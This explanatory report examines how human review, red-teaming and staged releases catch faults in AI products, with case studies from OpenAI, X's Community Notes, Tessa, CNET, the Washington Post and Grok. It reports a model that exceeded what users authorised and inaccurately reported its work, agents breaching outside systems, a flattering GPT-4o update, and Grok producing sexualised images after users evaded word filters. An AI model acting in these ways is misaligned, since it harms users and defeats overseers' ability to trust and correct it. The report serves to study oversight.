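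Human judgement is still important in deciding how serious a fault is. Some of Anthropic's testers asked the chatbot for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers could not be sure that the testers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. A confident but useless recipe would look dangerous to most people. Other testers got the chatbot to produce what seemed to be private addresses, some of which turned out to be invented. An expert, or someone who checks the facts, can tell which replies are real risks. Software that labels millions of replies will repeat the same error unless a person notices it.

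The two approaches also work well together, because people can invent an attack and software can then try it on every new model. The 2025 contest produced attacks that researchers could reuse this way to keep finding faults long after the contest ended.

### Does red-teaming reassure more than it protects?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent red-teaming exercises and the research on them. They found that people use "red-teaming" to describe many different activities, and that its proper role in regulation is unclear. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they say that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They suggest a list of questions to guide future exercises.

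If a company announced that 100 experts had spent three months testing a product, readers still wouldn't know whether the testers found anything serious or whether anyone fixed it. The number of testers, like a count of removed comments, measures activity rather than harm prevented. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations have strong incentives to keep their findings private, because the results can be offensive or embarrassing. Anthropic released its red-teaming attempts anyway, which lets outsiders check how varied they were.

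*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* instead criticizes testers for focusing too narrowly on technical weaknesses in the model. Red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, and a technically sound chatbot may still be a bad idea for a particular group of users. On this view, red-teaming is useful but only a small part of what a company needs to do.

Practitioners at Microsoft responded to such doubts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws eight lessons from more than 100 red-teaming exercises. They say they imitate real attacks on complete products, including the software around the model. This answers part of the criticism, because testing the model alone would miss a fault in how a product handles users' files, for example. But case studies of faults that testers found can't show how many users would have been harmed without the tests.

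Other organisers have tried to recruit more varied testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open to all US residents. It enrolled 457 people, who attacked three models. Testers in a separate challenge in Singapore looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. People fluent in a language are more likely than an English-speaking team to notice insults in it, but the developer still has to act on their reports.

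Critics and practitioners both accept that testers find real faults, so they disagree less than the phrase "security theater" suggests. It is unclear how often those findings change a product, and most of the public evidence consists of examples that companies chose to share. A company could provide much better evidence by publishing, for each serious fault, what it changed and how often the fault appeared in fresh tests and in later use.

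### China's 90% pass mark

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets a numerical pass mark for AI outputs. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official filing process for AI services that could influence public opinion.

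The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and updates it at least once a month. It then carries out these checks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Software judges the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
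| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Without the last check, a model could pass the first three by refusing almost everything, much as Anthropic's rejection sampling reduced harm partly through evasive replies. The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. Providers must also have a process for repeating their safety assessment after important updates.

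The test questions concentrate on risky subjects, and the standard applies its 10% limit on harmful answers before any filter removes some of them. A pass therefore doesn't mean that 10% of what the public sees may be harmful. If one in 1,000 ordinary questions resembled those in the test bank, a model that just passed would give about 100 harmful answers per million questions before filtering.

But the average can hide a complete failure on one risk. Danger to physical or mental health is one of the 31 risks, and the bank needs to contain only 20 questions about it. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. A model could answer all ten dangerously and lose only one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, although ten questions are too few to measure any risk precisely.

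The result also depends on how many harmful answers the reviewers notice. If they catch 60%, a model that answers 16% of the questions harmfully will appear to have a rate of 9.6% and pass. If they catch only a third, as physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment, a model with a true rate of nearly 30% could pass. The software check helps somewhat, but only if it catches harmful answers that people miss. Even if no harmful answers are found, a sample of this size can't rule out rare harms.

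"Harm" has a broad meaning here. The 31 risks include discrimination and invasion of privacy, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image. A high score therefore reflects political control as well as protection of users, and readers can't tell from the overall score how well a model protects users.

If companies follow the standard, people read a substantial sample of answers. Its English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how well the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and updating their models so quickly. There seem to be no published figures on how many models failed the test, what their developers then changed, or whether users encountered less harm.

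### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to replace GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. This is a rare public case of test results stopping the launch of a major AI product.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why the company cancelled the launch. The model had improved in some ways, including "model laziness", but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting its work, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

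An agent that acts without permission can do more harm if it also misreports what it did. If it deletes files and reports that everything went as planned, the user may not find out until the backup is gone, whereas an accurate report might have let them restore the files. Removal after release offers little protection against such actions because they may be impossible to reverse.

Automated tests probably played a large part in detecting the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) says in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published two months later, lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has not said which of these revealed the faults, or how many of the model's outputs people read.

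People clearly made the decision to delay the model, however. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today, attributes the delay to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. Staff had to weigh the model's greater persistence, which helps it finish difficult tasks, against its unauthorised behaviour. In a single average score, the improvements might have cancelled out the faults. Managers can also release a model despite testers' doubts, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that some testers had felt had something wrong with it.

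OpenAI was under pressure from more than the test results. One of its agents had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June, and others had breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. The company had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it. Without these other pressures, OpenAI might have responded to the same scores by launching with extra safeguards.

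Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented. OpenAI has not published the model's scores or an estimate of how often users would have encountered its faults. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, which has faults of its own, so the benefit is only the additional harm that GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused. Those customers also went without the newer model's improvements.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it, since a company that can shelve a dangerous model can also release one. Outside testers are starting to examine the evidence behind such decisions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, says the research group's staff will spend six weeks inside the company checking how well its alignment tests capture deception and other misbehaviour. They will report to OpenAI and the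 public, but OpenAI will still make the release decision.

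## Records of AI products whose early or individual outputs people reviewed

Once a company releases a product, its own records are usually the only evidence of what people caught during early use. OpenAI has published a long series of these records, and it tried a different form of review with each product. The most complete records come from the social media platform X, where volunteers judge AI-written notes before the public sees them. Ideally, the records for each product would show what share of the outputs a person saw, what changed as a result, and whether harm per output fell as more people got access.

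### GPT-2: stages without supervision

In early 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user types. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce disinformation, so it released GPT-2 one size at a time. The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that misuse of the August version could still change its plans.

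According to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI kept to its original schedule, even though others had released larger models since August, because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

OpenAI had almost no way to supervise what GPT-2 wrote, since anyone who downloaded the model could run it on their own computer. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of the company's August findings, notes that OpenAI had found no malicious uses and that five other groups had already replicated the full model. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence of safety, because a spammer who used GPT-2 had no reason to announce it. Given the replications, delaying the full model's release kept it only from people who couldn't build their own. So few outputs were observed that nobody can say whether harm per output changed from one release stage to the next.

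### GPT-3: approving the application

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and, from June 2020, let developers connect their applications to it. OpenAI had to approve each application before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. In February 2021 the company said it would not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts.

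OpenAI reviewed applications built on GPT‑3 before their release, but not each output. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using the model, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 readers to review everything. For text posted on social media, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* asked users to review each output by hand before sharing it, but there seems to be no record of how many did.

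By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI did not say how many its application reviewers had caught and how many it found later through monitoring. Staff had prepared for political disinformation, but they also found adverts for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. A reviewer who asks a developer about the expected dangers would probably miss such uses.

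OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because it feared that people would generate long fake articles. During early use, it let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. This is one of the few cases in which a company tested a restriction in live use and published the result, though OpenAI gave no numbers.

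OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in November 2021 but continued to review applications. The review ended a year later. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), on 25 October 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. A developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and would cause less friction.

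OpenAI may have been right, but it does not seem to have published figures to support the claim. The switch happened on a known date, so comparing violations before and after it could have provided the kind of evidence that researchers have from Wikipedia and Facebook groups. OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for a few uses. Since 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to its models have needed that approval.

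### DALL·E 2: one published rate

OpenAI's clearest figures come from the DALL·E 2 preview, in which users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May 2022. Jang reported that the company's system had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed cases.

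The published 0.05% rate covers only images that users saved or shared, although The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* describes it as a share of all the images that users generated. Through these flags, reviewers saw at most one in 2,000 of the saved or shared images.

The preview led to looser rules as well as stricter ones. In May OpenAI planned to keep asking users not to share realistic pictures with faces, but it lifted that limit in June, soon after publishing its encouraging first figures. By July, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company was rejecting both uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it had refined its filters.

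Users had also flagged biased pictures. Partly in response, OpenAI changed how the system handled requests such as "firefighter" that didn't specify a person's race or gender. In an internal evaluation after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

In September the company dropped the waiting list and began letting people upload and edit faces, with new safety software to limit misuse, according to *DALL-E Waitlist* (2022). Jang's update in May did not specify what rate of violations would justify wider access. Utah's agreements on AI prescriptions, by contrast, set out in advance when physicians may reduce their checks.

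OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day in September, but gives no new figure for flagged images. If users had kept or shared all of those images, and 15 in every 100,000 had broken the rules, as in May, reviewers would have confirmed about 300 violations a day. Two days would have produced more violations than the first weeks of the preview. By November, people were making over 4 million images a day. Harm per image may have fallen as access widened, but it would have had to fall very far to keep total harm from rising.

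### Sora 2: less information about a riskier product

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, which makes videos with sound that users can share in a social feed. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company at first limited access to invited users, restricted all video uploads and any image uploads that showed a realistic person, and set stricter limits for content involving minors.

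People review only part of what Sora's users make. SecurityBrief Asia reports that software checks the request, the video frames and a transcript of the audio to block unsafe videos before the user gets them. Software then scans whatever users post to the feed, while human reviewers focus on the most serious harms. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many videos those reviewers saw or what proportion broke the rules, so less data is available than there was for DALL·E 2 three years earlier.

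OpenAI has since relaxed one launch restriction. According to its *Creating with Sora safely*, users can now upload images of people if they first declare that everyone shown has consented. Videos made from these images face stricter checks than others and carry a watermark when users share them. But neither software nor a human reviewer can tell from a picture whether the person shown agreed to its use, and someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner can lie about consent.

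OpenAI knew about this danger at launch. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, points out that the company's documents listed misuse of people's likenesses and harmful deepfakes as a risk. The article also raises questions about consent and copyright. Without rates from before and after the change, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new checks made up for the looser rule.

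### AI-written notes that volunteers must approve

On X, users can propose short notes, called Community Notes, that correct misleading posts or add context. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose them too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had described this arrangement a few months earlier. People and language models would both write notes, but only people would rate them, and those ratings would decide which notes the public sees. A harmful output here is a note that misleads readers about a post.

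Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, explain how an AI writer gains access in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Software first checks the writer's 50 most recent notes, for example to make sure that at least 95% have working links. X then limits how many notes the writer can submit each day according to its hit rate, so each writer goes through its own staged release based on volunteers' ratings. The hit rate is the number of recent notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total number of recent notes, not counting undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

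A simple majority cannot get a note published, because supporters of one political side could then outvote the other. Instead, X's software looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generously this person tends to rate. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the person and the note, which the software estimates from past patterns of agreement. The remainder, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. It stays low if only left-leaning raters like a note, because shared views can explain their approval, and rises if raters on both sides like it. X publishes a note when *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes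 some further checks.

The formula also favours notes with many ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the software in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If *r* is the average of what the note's real ratings contribute to its helpfulness, and *k* is the number of ratings, then

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

A note with ten ratings needs an *r* of 0.76 to reach the threshold, but one with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note over the threshold, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

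### How many AI notes pass

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them to the public, twice the share for human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap over a later period. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

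| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | AI notes rated unhelpful | Human notes rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | 18.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose were twice as likely to pass as human notes in general. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged as misleading, and corrections to such posts probably have a better chance of approval. Much of the AI writers' lead in the other two studies may therefore come from the posts they work on.

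Li and Bakker's comparison had a bias in the other direction. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note, so the human notes collected more ratings. The researchers therefore looked at people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same score 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. On average, they scored the AI notes slightly higher.

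Raters thought that AI notes had better sources and less biased language than human notes, but more often called them unnecessary, for instance when the AI had corrected a joke as if it were serious. They did not find the AI notes much more accurate. Raters called the note incorrect in about 10% of all ratings of AI notes, compared with 11% for human notes, based on Purnell's figures.

The raters stopped some serious errors. Columbia Journalism Review found one AI note that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021" and another that called Trump a private citizen. X published neither. But raters on both sides can like a note that is wrong, and none of these studies measured how many of the published AI notes contained errors.

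### What the volunteers miss and what waiting costs

People have rated every note that the public sees, which is far more human review than any of OpenAI's products received, but most of what the AI writes never reaches a person. The largest AI writer, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, produced 52% of all notes published in June 2026. When it worked through X's largest list of suspect posts, it drafted notes for about 77,000 of them, but software allowed it to submit notes for only 12%. Raters then approved a note for about one in ten of the posts that had submitted notes.

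The raters are volunteers, so X can't assign them to the notes that most need attention. In De and colleagues' data, the median AI note had 12 raters, compared with 23 for the median human note. Purnell found that only 718 of the AI notes ended up rated unhelpful, while X held back about 25,000 that were neither approved nor rejected.

Many of those may have been false alarms. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes, written by people and AI, that met all the other main requirements. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way. Laprevotte also tested a looser rule on past data. This rule publishes a note if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X has already published. It would have added 35,945 notes, which a broad sample of raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's own rule published.

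X has also tried having volunteers suggest changes to AI-drafted notes, which the AI then rewrites. De and colleagues found that the notes became more helpful with revision, but X showed only 1.8% of them. Each new version needed fresh ratings, and only 41% of the people who had rated the first version came back to rate the second. The volunteers were also more politically polarised than other raters, which makes agreement harder to reach.

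A misleading post keeps spreading while its note waits for approval. Laprevotte reports that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and earlier research found that about 80% of a post's engagement came before its note. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. If all engagement falls that much, a note that arrives after 80% of it prevents only about 9% of the total. Most of the average delay seems to come from waiting for ratings. Purnell found that notes that got a verdict waited an average of more than 20 hours for it, although about half had one within roughly six hours.

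The share of AI notes that passed held steady at first as AI writers submitted more of them. It was 18.5% in October 2025, when they submitted 1,656 notes, and 19.4% in February 2026, when they submitted 8,109. This is mildly reassuring, but X's limits let successful writers submit more notes than others, which would tend to keep the rate up. The rate also measures raters' approval rather than harm.

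### Why the company figures are hard to interpret

OpenAI chose which numbers to release. It published the DALL·E 2 rate when the rate was low, and no comparable figure seems to be available for GPT-3, although the company said in 2022 that it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can check what the company says about them. Li and Bakker could report that X showed their AI's notes less often than human notes on the same posts, a result that a company might have left out.

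Even a full set of figures would be hard to interpret when several things changed at once. Between May and September 2022, OpenAI changed its filters, its detection system and its rules on faces, and let in more than a million new users. If the share of flagged images had fallen from 0.05% to 0.02% in that time, the product might have become safer, but the new detector might also have missed more, or the new users might have requested fewer harmful images. X's figures have the same problem, because in late 2025 it added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

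Miller and colleagues partly solved this problem by not updating the Community Writer's code, models or lists of posts it worked from for four weeks in June 2026, so that they could measure a stable system. An image company could likewise pause updates before and after it widens access, and have people judge a random sample of images under the same rules each time. If violations were as rare as in the DALL·E 2 preview, each sample would need about 310,000 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half in the violation rate. At ten seconds an image, reviewing each sample would take about 870 hours.

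## Case reports of launches that caused harm

After a launch goes badly enough, journalists, regulators or the company itself may work out who checked the product, what they found and how long the harm lasted. Unlike routine company records, these accounts often include the warnings that managers received before release.

Five launches are well enough documented to compare. Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. CNET, a technology news site, published AI-drafted articles. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in 2025, made the model flatter users. The Washington Post offered podcasts with AI-written scripts. Grok, the chatbot on X, made sexualised pictures of real people.

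| Case | Checks by people before release | Main step that failed | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa (2023) | Experts wrote the original replies, but not the generated ones | No review | About a day after a public complaint |
| CNET (2022–23) | An editor reviewed each article | Review missed the fault | About two months for the oldest articles |
| GPT-4o (April 2025) | Expert testers tried the model | Managers overruled testers' doubts | Five days |
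| Washington Post (December 2025) | Staff judged scripts in three rounds | Managers overruled failed tests | The podcasts kept running |
| Grok (2025–26) | Privacy assessments of some features | Correction came too late | 11 to 17 days after the companies knew |

### Tessa: generated replies that nobody had checked

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. At first, Tessa could only choose among replies that psychologists had written and approved in advance. In a randomised trial of 700 women, published in 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues found that Tessa's users became less worried about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

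Cass, the company that ran the software, later added generative AI to it. At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa and posted its answers online. Tessa advised her to weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which could be dangerous for the people it was supposed to help. NEDA took Tessa down about a day after her post.

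The trial's good results applied only to the version with fixed replies, and no public account describes anyone testing the generated replies to the same standard. NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity hadn't seen such advice before. This is weak reassurance, because someone who wanted to lose weight might have welcomed the advice instead of reporting it.

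### CNET: editors who missed the errors

In November 2022, CNET began publishing personal finance explainers drafted by an in-house AI tool. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that an editor had checked each one. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and according to Fortune (2023), readers could find out about the AI only by clicking on it.

In January 2023 the technology site Futurism revealed CNET's experiment and reported errors in one of the articles. CNET's correction ran to more than 160 words, by The Desk's count. Among other things, CNET had to change "APR" to "APY", an interest rate that, unlike APR, includes the interest a saver earns on earlier interest.

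CNET then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 (53%), according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Guglielmo said that a small number needed substantial corrections, while others had minor faults such as vague wording or an incomplete company name. Editors also changed some articles because of plagiarism. Some of the corrected articles covered very basic subjects. *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023) lists one called "What Is Compound Interest?"

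The 53% figure doesn't show what share of errors the editors missed, because CNET has not said how many they fixed before publication. An audit strict enough to count vague wording might also find faults in many human-written articles, and CNET does not seem to have audited any for comparison. Still, the case confirms that reviewers outside the laboratory can approve a fluent draft with serious errors, as most of the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment. The auditors probably did better than the first editors partly because they knew there were errors to find.

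CNET paused the tool, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. It later made its use of AI clearer to readers, but has not published how many people read the faulty articles. Late correction may have been more useful here than on social media, since people look up explanations of savings accounts for months or years after publication.

### GPT-4o: a vague doubt against good scores

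OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one that pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good before launch. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new model with those of users who had the old one. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy either. Managers weighed the good scores against the testers' vague doubts and decided to launch the update.

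The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test then measured, among other things, how many thumbs up the new model received. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will score well on such a test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

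ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has not published how many of them used the faulty version or were harmed by it. If one in 100,000 weekly users had made a bad decision because of that version, that would be 5,000 people.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That is easy to see in hindsight, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and has not revealed how often testers had doubts about the other four. If testers had doubts about all five, a rule of stopping for every doubt would have blocked good updates along with the bad one.

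OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to test for sycophancy and let volunteers try some models early. The following year, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. That decision is consistent with the new policy but does not prove that the policy led to it.

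### The Washington Post: failed tests before launch

The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its app in December 2025. AI writes a script for each listener from the Post's articles. In three rounds of tests before the launch, staff marked between 68% and 84% of scripts as unpublishable, according to an internal review reported in *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025).

Those percentages come from a document shared with the news site Semafor. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* gives a failure rate of roughly two-thirds, which matches the best of the three rounds. In replies published by both outlets, a Post spokesperson defended the launch as a normal way to develop a product and did not dispute the figures.

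The Post had told testers to fail scripts when in doubt, which raised the failure rate, so a failed script was not necessarily harmful. But even if half of the failures were due to excessive caution, about a third of scripts or more were unfit to publish. Four staff members described faults ranging from mispronounced names to invented quotations, and some podcasts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

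Faults this common are easy to find. If 68% of scripts are bad, there is only about a one in 90,000 chance that ten scripts picked at random are all good. The internal review also warned that small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label warning listeners of errors, and promised to keep working with the newsroom on the problems.

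According to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, some of the product team saw the errors as a normal part of a test release. That is reasonable for a misplaced button, but an invented quotation can damage the person it is attributed to. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reported that the app told listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, but few people will do that while driving or washing up. Editors also cannot publish one correction that reaches everybody who heard a mistake, because listeners hear different scripts.

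The Post kept the podcasts running despite the objections. It does not seem to have published listener numbers or later error rates, so the size of the harm is unknown.

A pass mark agreed before testing, like the ones Utah set for Legion's AI, would probably have stopped this launch, since hardly any newspaper would have chosen a mark that allowed a launch when two-thirds of scripts failed. It would have been less likely to stop the GPT-4o update, which scored well on the tests OpenAI ran.

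### Grok: millions of pictures before the first restriction

Grok's developer, xAI, is a sister company of X Corp., which runs X. People can use Grok inside X or in a separate app, where other people see a picture it makes only if the user shares it. They can also tag @Grok in a public thread, and Grok then posts its picture there. Around the end of 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress people, including children, in photographs.

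Most of these dates come from the fullest official account so far, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The peak in requests comes from an analysis by Peryton Intelligence, a firm that studies online hate, quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

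| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other users' |
| 28 December | The companies learn of the sexualised pictures and start their crisis protocol |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak at 199,612 in a day |
| 8 January | xAI restricts sexualised deepfakes by @Grok and limits the account's image generation to paying users |
| 14 January | xAI extends the restrictions on deepfakes to Grok inside X and to the separate app |

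The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million in total. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 such images in total. Because 101 is a small number, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

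The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day, according to a copy of the article that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published. The newspaper used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and then people checked a selection. CCDH's figure works out at about 270,000 images a day, but it also covers men and children. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it collected between 25 December and 1 January.

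The three counts roughly agree despite using different samples and definitions, which makes the scale hard to doubt. None of them measures how many people were harmed, because one woman may appear in hundreds of the pictures, and other pictures may show invented people or users who edited photographs of themselves.

The companies say they knew about the problem on 28 December. CCDH's count begins the next day, so all 3 million sexualised images it counted came after that. If xAI had switched off image generation on the 28th and kept it off until the restrictions of 8 January, it would have prevented nearly all of them, but it would also have blocked about 1.6 million other images.

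People could have approved each picture before release, though users would have had to wait. Grok was making about 420,000 pictures a day, and at ten seconds each, about 145 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all. But xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to former employees who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

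### What xAI and X had checked

X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, the image model that Grok used from December 2024. Its successor, Grok Imagine, arrived in July 2025, but X Corp. did not update the assessment to cover it until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account was merely another way to reach the same features. xAI overlooked the difference between a private reply and a published output.

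xAI also had filters, which looked for words such as "child" and compared pictures with databases of known abuse images. Users got around the word filters with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" or "floss", and the databases could not match new pictures.

The companies blamed "adversarial users" who had evaded these safeguards. But Grok had produced sexual images of people without their consent as early as August 2024, according to Lawfare. Siddiqui and colleagues found that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that such tools could produce illegal images. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. If that is right, a tester who tried two such requests before the December launch would have had a 99% chance of seeing Grok comply at least once.

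So Grok could also go in the table as a case of overruled warnings. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes another former employee, who described little or no remaining safety review of the models beyond basic measures. These accounts come from former employees, some of them anonymous, and xAI did not answer the Washington Post's detailed questions. The Canadian findings support their main point that the companies launched the feature without properly assessing its risks.

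### How well the correction worked

The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from over half to nearly 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' figures in the Canadian findings. X Corp. told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the number of violations. Requests had peaked six days before the first restriction, so part of the fall may reflect declining interest.

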